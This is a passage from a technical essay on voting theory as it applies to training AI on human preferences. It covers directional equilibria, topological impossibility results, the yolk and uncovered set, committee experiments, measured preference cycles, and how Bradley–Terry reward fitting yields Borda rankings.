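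The same thing happens with more people. Matthews showed that if the number of voters is odd and one voter's preferred direction is the Condorcet direction, the others must form pairs, and each pair's preferred directions, suitably weighted, must either cancel or add up to the Condorcet direction. In two dimensions, this only requires the two members of a pair to be on opposite sides of the Condorcet direction. In three, both of their preferred directions and the Condorcet direction must lie in a single plane, which happens only by coincidence. Norman Schofield used Matthews's conditions to show that, for typical preferences, there are points without a Condorcet direction arbitrarily close to every point in the space. This holds in three or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, and in four or more if it is even.

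Merrill and colleagues point out that most conflict in the US Congress and Supreme Court seems to take place in one or two dimensions. If the same is true of disagreement about AI behaviour, their two-dimensional results apply. With more dimensions, a developer can still find changes that everyone supports, such as the cut in wordiness, but a majority will nearly always want to combine them with other changes.

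### Adding up the arrows

Instead of putting directions to a vote, a developer could add them together. A directional equilibrium is a point at which people's preferred directions, each given length one, sum to zero:

Σᵢ ∇uᵢ(x) / |∇uᵢ(x)| = 0

*Directional equilibria* (Chung and Duggan, 2018) describes a directional equilibrium as a point that is stable when every voter applies a force along their gradient. The forces are equally strong, so a group's pull depends on its size and direction, not on the distance to its ideal point.

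At (3, 2), the sideways pulls of A and B cancel. Each also pulls towards less frankness with a force of 0.555, while C pulls the other way with a force of 1, which leaves a net pull of 0.11 towards less frankness. At the triangle's Fermat point, (3, 1.73), all three pulls cancel. With Euclidean preferences, a directional equilibrium is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal point.

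The arrows also balance at the ordinary mean, (3,2), if they keep their full length. From there, the arrows to the three ideal points are (−3,−2), (3,−2) and (0,4), which sum to zero. The mean minimises the total squared distance to these points.

Using the mean assumes that someone twice as far from their ideal cares twice as much about the next small step, while using the geometric median assumes that everyone cares equally about that step, however far they are from their ideal. If C's ideal point moves from (3,6) to (3,12), the mean moves to (3,4), but the geometric median stays at (3,1.73) because C still pulls in the same direction with the same force. A group therefore can't gain influence over the geometric median by exaggerating how far it wants to go, although it might gain by misreporting the direction.

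Minorities can do worse under equal pull than under the mean. If A makes up 60 per cent of the public and B and C 20 per cent each, the geometric median is A's ideal point, (0,0), because B and C together pull less than A. The mean is (1.8, 1.2), which gives both minorities some influence on the result.

Comparisons alone can't settle which assumption is right, because multiplying one person's utility by ten changes none of that person's answers. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* similarly concludes that it is generally impossible to learn the scale of people's utilities without monetary payments. It instead defines the scale so that everyone gains equally from a little more power over the outcome. With quadratic utilities and a very large population, some outcome then both gives everyone equal power and maximises total utility. This is a principled way to choose a scale,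 but it is still a choice about how much each person's feelings should count.

### Iterative Local Voting

A developer doesn't need to know anyone's ideal point to find a balance point. *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2018) proposes a procedure that asks people only for small adjustments. It starts from any point and picks a voter at random. That voter moves the point to wherever they like best within a small neighbourhood, and the next voter starts from the result. In a large population, nobody votes twice. The neighbourhood's radius at step t is r₀/t, which shrinks quickly enough for random fluctuations to die away but slowly enough for the point to travel as far as it needs to.

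Garg and colleagues compared three shapes of neighbourhood. An L¹ neighbourhood limits the total of the changes on all axes, an L² neighbourhood limits the straight-line distance, and an L∞ neighbourhood limits the change on each axis separately. They proved that the procedure converges with probability one in several cases, including these:

| Neighbourhood | Assumption about utility | End point |
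|---|---|---|
| L¹ | Falls with the largest gap on any one axis | Smallest average loss of this kind |
| L² | Falls with straight-line distance | Geometric median |
| L∞ | A sum of separate concave functions, one for each axis | Median on each axis |

The proofs treat each vote as a noisy step uphill on the public's average utility, as in stochastic gradient descent. They assume a closed, bounded and convex policy space and a smooth enough spread of ideal points. A more general result for L² neighbourhoods is that the procedure, if it converges, ends at a directional equilibrium, provided that people push in the direction of their gradient and the average push varies smoothly across the space. Whether the procedure always converges was an open question.

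The shape of the neighbourhood can determine where the model ends up. Suppose people's ideal points are scattered closely around A, B and C. With L² neighbourhoods, the model ends up near (3, 1.73). With L∞ neighbourhoods, it ends up near (3, 0), because each axis settles at its median and two of the three groups want hardly any frankness. The preferences are the same in both cases, so a developer who chooses a neighbourhood shape for convenience is also choosing a voting rule.

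Garg and colleagues tested the procedure on the US federal budget with over 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Workers used sliders to adjust defence, healthcare, income tax, and a combined category for transport, science and education. For each type of neighbourhood, three separate groups each worked from two starting points, giving six runs. Other workers stated their ideal budget. In pilots, the first few voters had too much influence because their steps were large, so the main experiment averaged votes in batches of ten and reduced the radius only about every 60 votes.

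Only the L∞ runs converged consistently. All six quickly reached the same budget, which almost exactly matched the medians of the budgets that the other workers had stated, except on healthcare. With L² neighbourhoods, runs by the same group converged on the same budget from different starting points, but the three groups settled on two different budgets. With L¹ neighbourhoods, even runs by the same group did not always reach the same budget. When the researchers divided each movement by the radius at the time, the voters' movements nearly cancelled out in almost every run, so the shrinking radius does not seem to explain the different end points.

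This is good evidence that the theory behind L² neighbourhoods misses something about real voters. People are probably indifferent over large ranges. Under L∞ rules, moving on one axis doesn't limit how far a voter can move on the others, so anybody far from their ideal should use the full allowance, but many did not. Even among workers who wrote longer than average explanations of their choices, only about 40 per cent of those far from their ideal on an item moved it as far as they could. This supports the idea that people don't push for every slight improvement, an assumption that also restores a core.

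The experiment also shows how easily an interface can influence results. When workers stated their ideal budget, the most common answer for every item was the slider's default position. The method may be harder to apply to AI than to budgets because dollar figures are easy to understand. A developer would have to explain what one more unit of caution means, then train a model to be that much more cautious.

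### When two people want opposite things

Arrows can also cancel when the developer needs an answer. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, showed that this is a problem for any rule, not just for addition. Suppose a rule takes one direction from each person and always returns a direction. We might ask it to meet three conditions:

- Continuity: a slight change in what people want makes only a slight change in the result.
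- Anonymity: swapping two people's answers makes no difference.
- Unanimity: if everyone wants the same direction, the result is that direction.

With two or more people and two or more dimensions, no rule meets all three.

A rule might combine two people's preferred directions by splitting the smaller angle between them. Suppose one person wants 0 degrees, which means more caution. If the other wants 179 degrees, the result is 89.5 degrees, which means more frankness, but if the other wants 181 degrees, the result is 270.5 degrees, which means less frankness. A 2-degree change in one person's answer reverses the result on an axis that neither person cares much about.

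No rule that satisfies both unanimity and anonymity can avoid the jump. In *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, Huang (2009) sketches a short proof for two people in two dimensions. Suppose both preferences start at 0 degrees, so that by unanimity the result is also 0. If the first person's preference then turns through a full circle while the second person's stays put, a continuous rule must bring the result back to where it began, after some whole number of turns, k. By anonymity, the result also makes k turns if only the second person's preference turns. It therefore makes 2k turns if the two preferences turn one after the other. If they turn together, unanimity forces the result to make exactly one turn. But we can get gradually from the first case to the second by having the second person's preference start turning a little earlier each time,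 and under a continuous rule the number of turns can't change along the way. So 2k would have to equal 1, which is impossible when k is a whole number.

*The Moebius strip and a social choice paradox* (1994) shows that this case is equivalent to a fact about the Möbius strip. If the order of the two people doesn't matter, the possible pairs of directions form a Möbius strip, and the pairs that agree form its edge. A suitable rule would have to shrink the whole strip onto its edge without tearing it.

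Lauwers's (1999) survey *Topological social choice* gives rules that each fail just one of the conditions. A rule that always returns the same direction is continuous and anonymous, but it violates unanimity because it returns that direction even when everyone wants another. Averaging the angles as numbers is anonymous and respects unanimity, but it is not continuous. For two people who nearly agree, at 1 and 359 degrees, it returns 180, almost the opposite of what both want. A third rule blends two people's directions with weights that depend on how much they disagree. It is continuous and respects unanimity, but it is not anonymous, because the first person always wins when the two want exactly opposite things.

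Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, found that for a broad class of preference spaces, a suitable rule exists for any number of people if and only if the space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a single point without tearing. A full circle of directions isn't contractible, because it has a hole in the middle, but an arc is. If everybody wants some mixture of more caution and more frankness, the preferred directions all fall within a quarter-circle, and taking the median angle works. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* constructs suitable rules for several kinds of single-peaked preferences, whose spaces are also contractible. For ideal points in a convex policy space, taking the mean works, so destinations avoid the problem that directions have, although they are harder for people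 to state. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) extends the approach to rankings of a finite list of options, with ties allowed, and proves that single-peaked rankings also form a contractible space.

Le Breton and Uriarte (1990) showed in *On the Robustness of the Impossibility Result in the Topological Approach* that the theorem depends on how one measures closeness between preferences, and therefore on what counts as a slight change. Lauwers calls the continuity condition controversial. But for angles on a plane, the usual measure puts 179 degrees close to 181, which seems hard to dispute.

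The simplest way around this problem is to allow "no change" as an answer. The rule averages the two arrows and keeps the average's length. If the two people agree, the average points in the direction they both want, at full length. If one wants 0 degrees and the other 179, the average points at 89.5 degrees, but its length is under 0.01. At exactly 180 degrees the length is zero, which means no change, and at 181 the average is just as short as at 179 but points nearly the opposite way. The result varies smoothly, and the rule meets all three conditions.

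"No change" has to be the limit of smaller and smaller changes. Huang's sketch shows that adding it as a separate option doesn't help, because a continuous rule could never cross from a direction to an option that no direction is close to. Huang credits Jones, Zhang and Simpson (2003) with the first rule that works for linear preferences once "no preference" is allowed as a limit. In Huang's analysis, the discontinuity comes from discarding the size of the total and keeping only its direction, not from adding people's preferences together.

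Averaging directions of change favours the status quo. If two equal camps want opposite changes, the changes cancel out and the model stays as it is, whether its present behaviour came from an earlier public vote or from the developer's own preferences.

### Which kinds of stability these methods secure

Aggregating directions still doesn't produce a target that is stable under majority voting. A Condorcet direction is majority-stable, but only as a direction, and it exists only from some starting points. The balance points are not majority-stable. A and B would vote to replace the geometric median, (3, 1.73), with (3, 1.5), and A and C would vote to replace (3, 0), the point that L∞ neighbourhoods produce, with (2, 1).

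The methods do better on procedural stability. Ties aside, a Condorcet direction wins whatever the order of the votes, and neither the geometric median nor the mean depends on which pairs of options people compare. But a directional equilibrium depends on how the developer measures the axes. Suppose two old units of frankness now count as one, while people's preferences stay the same. A given change in frankness now uses up less of a person's push, so A and B put more of their push into reducing it. The balance point falls from 1.73 to 0.87 on the old scale, while the mean of the ideal points doesn't change.

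Iterative Local Voting can converge, and there is a proof that it does when people's utilities have the right form. The steps must shrink for this to work. If a developer instead moves the model half a unit each time in the direction of the summed arrows, it alternates forever between (3, 2) and (3, 1.5), on either side of the equilibrium. But shrinking steps also give each later voter less influence, so a procedure that has settled will respond slowly if the public changes its mind.

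Chichilnisky's theorem rules out any continuous, anonymous and unanimity-respecting rule that must always name a direction. Balance points avoid this because they allow the arrows to cancel, and the geometric median can be very robust. In the earlier example with five groups, moving one group from (3,6) to (3.3,6) emptied the core, which had been at (3,2). The geometric median, also at (3,2), doesn't move. After the shift, the four outer groups pull on that point with a combined force of 0.07, far too little to outweigh the group whose ideal point is there.

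## How far majority choice wanders when there is no core

The number of votes needed to follow one of McKelvey's paths across the policy space depends on how close people's views are to exact balance, which the yolk measures.

### The yolk

The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If the number of voters is odd and there is a core, all the median lines pass through the core, so the yolk has a radius of zero. With three equal groups at (0,0), (6,0) and (3,6), the median lines are the sides of the triangle and every line that enters it through a corner. The yolk is therefore the triangle's inscribed circle. The circle's radius is twice the triangle's area divided by the triangle's perimeter, 36/19.4, or about 1.85, and its centre is at about (3, 1.85).

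The yolk's radius, r, limits how far one vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre. If a majority replaces x with y, then y must be closer than x to the median line perpendicular to the line from x to y. That median line passes within r of the centre, so y can be at most 2r farther from the centre than x is. A behaviour therefore beats any rival that is more than 2r farther from the centre. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, credit this rule to McKelvey. They also cite a result that it is far easier to construct sequences of votes leading towards the centre than away from it.

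In the earlier example with five groups, where a slight shift by one group emptied the core, the yolk's radius is only about 0.05. Moving the model from (3,2) to a point 30 units from the centre would take at least 9 votes with the three groups and about 300 with the five. McKelvey's theorem applies to both populations, but the model could plausibly drift that far by accident only with the three groups.

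### Covering and the uncovered set

A behaviour x covers y if x beats y and everything that beats x also beats y. Majority rule then gives little reason to choose y, since x beats it and withstands every challenge that y does. The uncovered set, which Nicholas Miller proposed in 1980, contains every behaviour that nothing covers. Miller showed that an uncovered behaviour either beats any given alternative directly or beats another behaviour that does. So if a majority replaces an uncovered target, at most two further votes are enough to bring it back.

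McKelvey's bound on the size of the uncovered set follows from the two-radius rule. Anything that beats the yolk's centre lies within 2r of it. A behaviour more than 4r from the centre loses to everything within 2r of the centre, so it loses to the centre and to everything that beats the centre. The centre therefore covers it, and the whole uncovered set lies within 4r of the centre. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987) used a computer to help reduce the bound to 3.7r.

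For the five groups, this confines the uncovered set to within 0.19 of a point near (3.05, 2). For the three groups, the bound is 6.9, which excludes nothing in the triangle because no corner is more than 4.2 from the centre. Feld and colleagues also worked out the exact set for three voters. A corner belongs to it only if the angle there is at least 60 degrees. The angles at A and B are about 63 degrees and the angle at C is about 53, so a sliver next to C, where frankness is above roughly 5.88, is covered. The rest of the triangle, more than 99.9 per cent of it, is uncovered. With three camps this far apart, the uncovered set rules out little beyond positions that everyone would already agree to change.

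McKelvey studied the set because different institutions might all lead to outcomes inside it, which would make the choice of institution matter less. In *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social choice* (1986), he proved that it contains the equilibrium outcomes of three institutions, including two-candidate elections and small committees whose members cooperate. These results assume that people anticipate what their rivals will do, which annotators judging isolated pairs do not. A result by Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel seems closer to AI training. They found that when proposals arise at random, outcomes under most reasonable procedures are concentrated within 4r of the centre.

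### What happens as the public grows

Feld, Grofman and Miller proved that adding two people never enlarges the yolk if the line between their ideal points crosses it. They also proved that, in two dimensions, fewer than a quarter of all ideal points can lie inside the yolk, so the yolk must be small if many people hold views near the middle.

Hu and Bailey (2024) cite a proof by Tovey that the radius shrinks to zero as more people are drawn at random. Like Tovey's stability results, this result holds only for a centred population. If people are spread evenly over the triangle with corners at A, B and C, the radius settles at about 0.23 as more people are added. With three equal blocs at the corners, it stays at 1.85.

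Correlated opinions also shrink the yolk. If C's ideal point were (3, 0.5) instead of (3, 6), nearly all the disagreement among the three groups would be about caution, and the radius would fall to 0.25. Adding dimensions can enlarge the yolk. The largest share of ideal points that it could contain rises from a quarter in two dimensions to a third in three, and approaches a half with more, so knowing that opinion is concentrated in the middle guarantees less.

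### Committees without an imposed agenda

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) tested what real groups do. According to *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2014), 65 five-person committees each chose a point on a blackboard. Each member's pay depended on the chosen point, and each had a different best point. A committee started at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose another point at any time, and the committee voted on it by majority. The meeting ended when a majority voted to stop.

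A core existed in 50 of the committees. Ten of them chose it exactly and most others ended up near it, which made the core the best of the 16 theories that Fiorina and Plott compared. For the other 15 committees, they moved one member's ideal point slightly so that there was no core. The outcomes still clustered, with less than half the variance of the committees that had a core but played for low stakes. This is strong evidence that behaviour does not change abruptly when the core disappears, but weaker evidence about what happens when members disagree deeply, because the preferences were still close to balanced.

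Fiorina and Plott had no theory that explained the clustering. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2006 reanalysis that computed the uncovered set for these 15 committees. Twelve committees had chosen a point inside the set, and one had chosen a point very close to its edge.

The same research group then ran 103 sessions of its own and published the results in 2008. Five-person committees exchanged anonymous messages by computer, while groups of 35 voted on paper with little or no communication. A randomly chosen member made each proposal. The experiments used two arrangements of ideal points for each group size.

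| Group | Outcomes in the uncovered set | In it or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, first arrangement | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 5 people, second arrangement | 17 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 10 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

The second row is better evidence for the uncovered set than the perfect score in the first. In the first row, the uncovered set filled 64 per cent of the Pareto set, so points chosen at random from the Pareto set would often have fallen inside it. In the second, it filled only 18 per cent, so about 5 of the 28 outcomes would have fallen inside it by chance, but 17 did. In the large groups, more than half of the outcomes fell outside the uncovered set. Palfrey objects that when there is no core, the uncovered set is often so large that its predictions are "rather nebulous", which is true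 of the three groups in the running example.

*The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) also reports experiments in which, when preferences shifted, outcomes followed a bounded region called the uncovered set but were not necessarily stable inside it.

Plott replicated the original findings with groups of 23 to 45 people, but *Experiments on the Core* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1981) found that committees' choices do not depend solely on whether a core exists. Eavey and Miller designed committees in which the core differed from an outcome that paid everyone reasonably well, and eight out of ten chose the fairer outcome. Salant and Goodstein proposed an explanation that does not involve fairness, which is that people ignore gains below some threshold. They estimated the threshold from their own experiment and found that it also fitted the earlier ones,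 including Eavey and Miller's. If they are right, indifference to small gains explains much of the stability of committees whose preferences are nearly balanced.

Committees may choose outcomes farther from the core when they decide repeatedly. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) reused two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee decide many times with the same preferences. Outcomes moved away from the core during the experiment. Behaviour again did not differ noticeably when the core was empty. This matters for AI because developers revise their models repeatedly, while most of the evidence for clustering comes from committees that met once.

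### Does cycling matter?

In 1980 the political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorems that politics had no equilibria to predict. He called it "the dismal science" for that reason and argued that without equilibria we can know little about the future. The economist Gordon Tullock had conjectured in 1967 that majority voting would stay within a small central area when there are many voters. In 1981 he asked why there is so much stability in practice if cycles are everywhere in theory.

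Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) replied to Riker in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, arguing that equilibrium and its absence are properties of models, and that a process with no equilibrium in one model can be regular in another. They also distinguished two properties that are often confused. An equilibrium retains a group if the group stays once it arrives, and attracts a group if votes lead there from elsewhere. In one of their examples, four voters have a core option that neither loses to nor beats any other option, so it retains the group but does not attract it. The committee experiments suggest that the uncovered set tends to attract groups, but that no particular point in it retains them.

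*Multidimensional chaos*, a chapter of Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2009), takes up the same theorems. The book's broader case against Riker is empirical. Mackie re-examines the historical episodes that Riker and others had presented as cycles and argues that almost none of them were cycles.

One reason for the stability may be that political disagreement has fewer dimensions than the number of issues suggests. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray, 2019) cites findings that a single dimension correctly predicts almost 90 per cent of votes in the US Congress and explains about 80 per cent of voters' opinions. Legislators vote only on what reaches the floor, though, so their votes may make opinion look simpler than it is.

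A case from Israel suggests that who takes part in the final decision matters as much as what the wider public wants. From 1996, Israelis elected the prime minister directly and cast a separate vote for parliament. Bianco and colleagues estimated parliament's uncovered set before and after the change. Voters' positions barely moved, but small parties gained seats, and the uncovered set grew from a single point to a sizeable region. Other things may have changed too, but a shift in seats can enlarge the uncovered set even if voters' positions stay the same. Likewise, a panel of annotators can have a much larger or smaller yolk than the public it is meant to represent.

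The theorems are consistent with outcomes that stay close together, and outcomes in experiments mostly do, so Riker was wrong to infer that nothing can be predicted. But his pessimism is partly justified when the public is divided into separate camps, because the region that contains the outcome can then be almost as large as the range of disagreement.

### A region as an alignment target

A developer still has to train the model towards something specific, and being uncovered is a weak requirement. In the running example, A's ideal point, (0,0), is uncovered, so a developer could give A exactly what it wants, ignore B and C, and truthfully report that no other behaviour covers the result.

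A central point is easier to defend. The yolk's centre and the strong point (the behaviour beaten by the smallest area of alternatives) are always uncovered. For the three groups, these are at (3, 1.85) and about (3, 1.77). The geometric median, (3, 1.73), and the mean, (3, 2), are nearby. Majorities would replace any of these four points, but the choice between them makes little difference compared with the distances between the groups.

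Voting would not necessarily lead to such a point. Bianco and colleagues tested whether committees are drawn to the strong point by dividing the space around it into quarters. If only closeness to the strong point mattered, each quarter should have held about a quarter of the outcomes. Instead, quarters that contained more of the uncovered set held more of the outcomes. A central target therefore has to be justified as a reasonable compromise rather than as a prediction of what the public would have chosen.

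Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019) justify the yolk's centre in another way. They treat each ideal point as known only to within some distance, which could represent vague preferences or a planner's caution. The smallest distance at which some point becomes undominated is the yolk's radius, and that point is the yolk's centre. If a developer can measure what the five groups want only to within 0.05, it can't identify any change from the centre that is sure to win a majority. With the three groups, the same is true only once the measurements can be off by 1.85. Better surveys would not remove the conflict among these three groups, though errors that large would hide it.

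Fast algorithms can find the yolk in two dimensions. In three or more, a popular shortcut can greatly underestimate its radius. McKelvey originally proposed the shortcut, which checks only the median planes that pass through as many ideal points as there are dimensions and so turns the problem into an easy linear programme. Hu and Bailey proved that the resulting radius can be arbitrarily small compared with the true one.

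The shortcut fails for the three groups if wordiness is added as a third axis and, as before, they all want it to be 0. The only plane through all three ideal points is then the one where wordiness is 0, and a ball of radius 0 is enough to touch it. The shortcut therefore gives a radius of 0, which would mean there is no conflict, although the true radius is still 1.85. The problem remains if the groups disagree slightly about wordiness, so a developer who adds an axis on which people nearly agree could wrongly conclude that a core almost exists. The shortcut is usually a good approximation when there are many voters and few dimensions.

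Computing the uncovered set is harder. Bianco and colleagues lay a grid over the policy space and check whether each point beats every other in one or two steps, starting with a coarse grid and refining it where needed. They note that the method extends to more dimensions, but the amount of computation rises steeply. A grid with 100 steps on each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six, and the test for covering compares points three at a time.

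## What preference training returns when majorities cycle

When a developer trains a model on human comparisons, the fitting procedure gives every response a score, even if majority preferences form a cycle. The developer therefore doesn't need to know whether the public's preferences have a core. How much this matters depends on how often people's judgments of AI outputs cycle and which response scores highest when they do.

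### When scores can match majorities

A reward model represents the majority relation if, in every pair, it gives the higher score to the response that most people prefer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that such a reward model exists if and only if the majority relation has no cycle. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, the scores would need to satisfy r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x), which is impossible. If there are no cycles or ties, the majority relation is a ranking, and any scores that follow its order represent it.

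They also calculated how likely a cycle is when rankings are random. In their model, each response has a fixed positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time with probabilities proportional to the weights. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and closer to 1/n for larger panels.

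Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but the random-ranking assumption weakens this conclusion. Under their model, a response with weight u ranks above one with weight v in a fraction u/(u + v) of all rankings, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If a very large public ranked responses this way, cycles would arise only through ties. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed number of annotators judge more and more responses, so chance majorities eventually conflict. This is a real problem for small annotation panels, but the conflict between groups A, B and C in the earlier example would persist however large the groups were.

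The same five researchers reached a more favourable result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They showed that standard reward fitting ranks a Condorcet winner first, if there is one, when the data contain a single verdict on each pair of responses. This happens when only one annotator judges each pair or the developer keeps only the majority's choice.

### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

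The most direct measurements of cycles come from comparisons of images and video. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared the work of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Five designers judged each criterion on 80 prompts. The researchers counted the prompts on which majority preferences contained a cycle, then did the same with samples of five people and four items from older datasets.

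| What five people ranked | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| AI graphic designs, depending on the criterion | 6.2–15.0% |
| Photo-style AI images | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Any four items, if all rankings are random | 21.1% |

All nine criteria had fewer cycles than random rankings would produce, although for five of them the difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ordering and do not form factions. But the low cycle counts don't show that there are no factions. If a panel splits into two camps that each agree internally, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycles occur, however much the camps disagree.

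Overall preference, which combines several considerations, had a cycle rate of 15 per cent in both panels of designers, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for the two typography criteria. Spatial theory predicts this pattern, but the difference is only 12 prompts against 5 or 6, and spatial accuracy, a narrow criterion, also had a rate of 15 per cent.

*TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate of majority cycles for video. Nine annotators ranked the outputs of up to 30 generators, and 7 per cent of the 394 sets of videos contained a cycle. Two annotators who compared the same pair agreed 83 to 85 per cent of the time if either had rejected one of the videos as unacceptable, but only 57 to 62 per cent of the time if neither video had any flagged defect. People therefore largely agree about what is bad, and the conflicts that could produce cycles are mostly about which good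 output is best.

For text, the evidence is less direct. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbots' answers. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the log odds of users preferring chatbot x to y, y to z and z to x would sum to zero. Xing found that 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds breaks this rule, against an average of 2.5 per cent from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is real but small, and it doesn't prove that any majorities cycle, because the log odds can fail to sum to zero even when majorities rank the chatbots consistently. The votes also pool many prompts and users.

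*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a Condorcet winner, GPT-4, among a selection of chatbots from the same site. But comparing a strong chatbot with weaker ones is a poor test of whether majorities cycle, since most people will agree about large differences in quality. A better test would have many people judge several responses to the same prompt. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), could support such a test because it has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

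Some reported cycles in AI data come from conflicting criteria rather than from majority votes among people. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests training methods on cycles that the researchers built by judging each pair of responses on a different criterion. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of a benchmark, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, speed and length. The researchers searched every combination of three measures for at least one cycle. Their result shows that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict and there are many options.

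Cycles therefore seem to be uncommon in small sets of outputs, but they should be more common in larger sets, which offer more chances for one to occur. Some will do little harm, because a cycle among responses that most people accept is much less serious than one that includes a response many people find unacceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each and found that at least two annotators accepted more than one response on 79.4 per cent of the prompts.

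### How many dimensions the disagreement has

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short open answers from English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value. Respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Some respondents wanted a model that behaves like a human and others rejected this, and they were similarly divided over safety guardrails.

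This suggests at least two dimensions of real conflict, which is enough for the results on empty cores to apply, but it doesn't tell us how many dimensions there are. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who left out truthfulness probably doesn't oppose it. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. More importantly, the disagreement could still lie mostly along one dimension if those who want strict guardrails also tend to dislike human-like behaviour. TASTE can't settle this either, because the designers judged each criterion on a separate set of prompts.

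Many respondents also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Some apparent conflicts would disappear if the model adapted to the user, but a comparison between two fixed responses can't record that.

### The voting rule inside the Bradley–Terry fit

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, x, y and z. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the public rank them x, y, z; 35 per cent rank them y, z, x; and 25 per cent rank them z, x, y. Then 65 per cent prefer x to y, 75 per cent prefer y to z, and 60 per cent prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

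The developer draws pairs of responses from some distribution D and records which one people prefer. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, Bradley–Terry fitting minimises

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to L, which gives the following condition for every response y:

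Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers y to an alternative drawn from D. Drawing y itself counts as a tie, worth one half. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

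A Borda score always exists, so the fit returns a ranking even when majorities cycle. But the ranking depends on D. The table shows the example's Borda scores for three ways of drawing the alternatives.

| Probability of drawing x, y, z | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.450 | y |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.370 | x |
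| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.545 | z |

People's preferences are the same in every row. When most of the alternatives are the same response, the response that beats it comes first. Any of the three can therefore win, and whoever picks the alternatives has considerable influence over which one does. Whichever wins, there is another response that at least 60 per cent of people prefer to it.

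Sampling also matters when there is no cycle. In one of Xing's examples, with the numbers filled in, 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but with uniform sampling its Borda score is 0.57 and B's is 0.59, so the fit ranks B first because B does well against C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that some sampling distribution always puts a Condorcet winner first. If nearly all the sampled alternatives are the winner itself, the winner scores about one half by tying with itself, and every other response scores less because it loses to the winner. This result is not much use to a developer, who would have to know the winner in advance.

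Borda scores favour responses that do fairly well against every alternative. In one set of videos that Tam and colleagues describe, the video with the highest win rate was the second choice of all three annotators. Scoring this way can produce a sensible compromise, but it can also reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### From scores to behaviour

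Training doesn't simply make the model give the highest-scoring response. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) the probability after training. The developer chooses π to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model is identical to the starting model and grows as the two diverge. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Therefore π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)e^(βr(y)), which is the formula given at the start.

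With uniform sampling, y's fitted score in the example is 0.07 higher than x's and 0.34 higher than z's. If all three responses start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained model gives y about 65 per cent of the time, x 33 per cent and z 2 per cent. It therefore gives y about twice as often as x, although 65 per cent of people prefer x to y.

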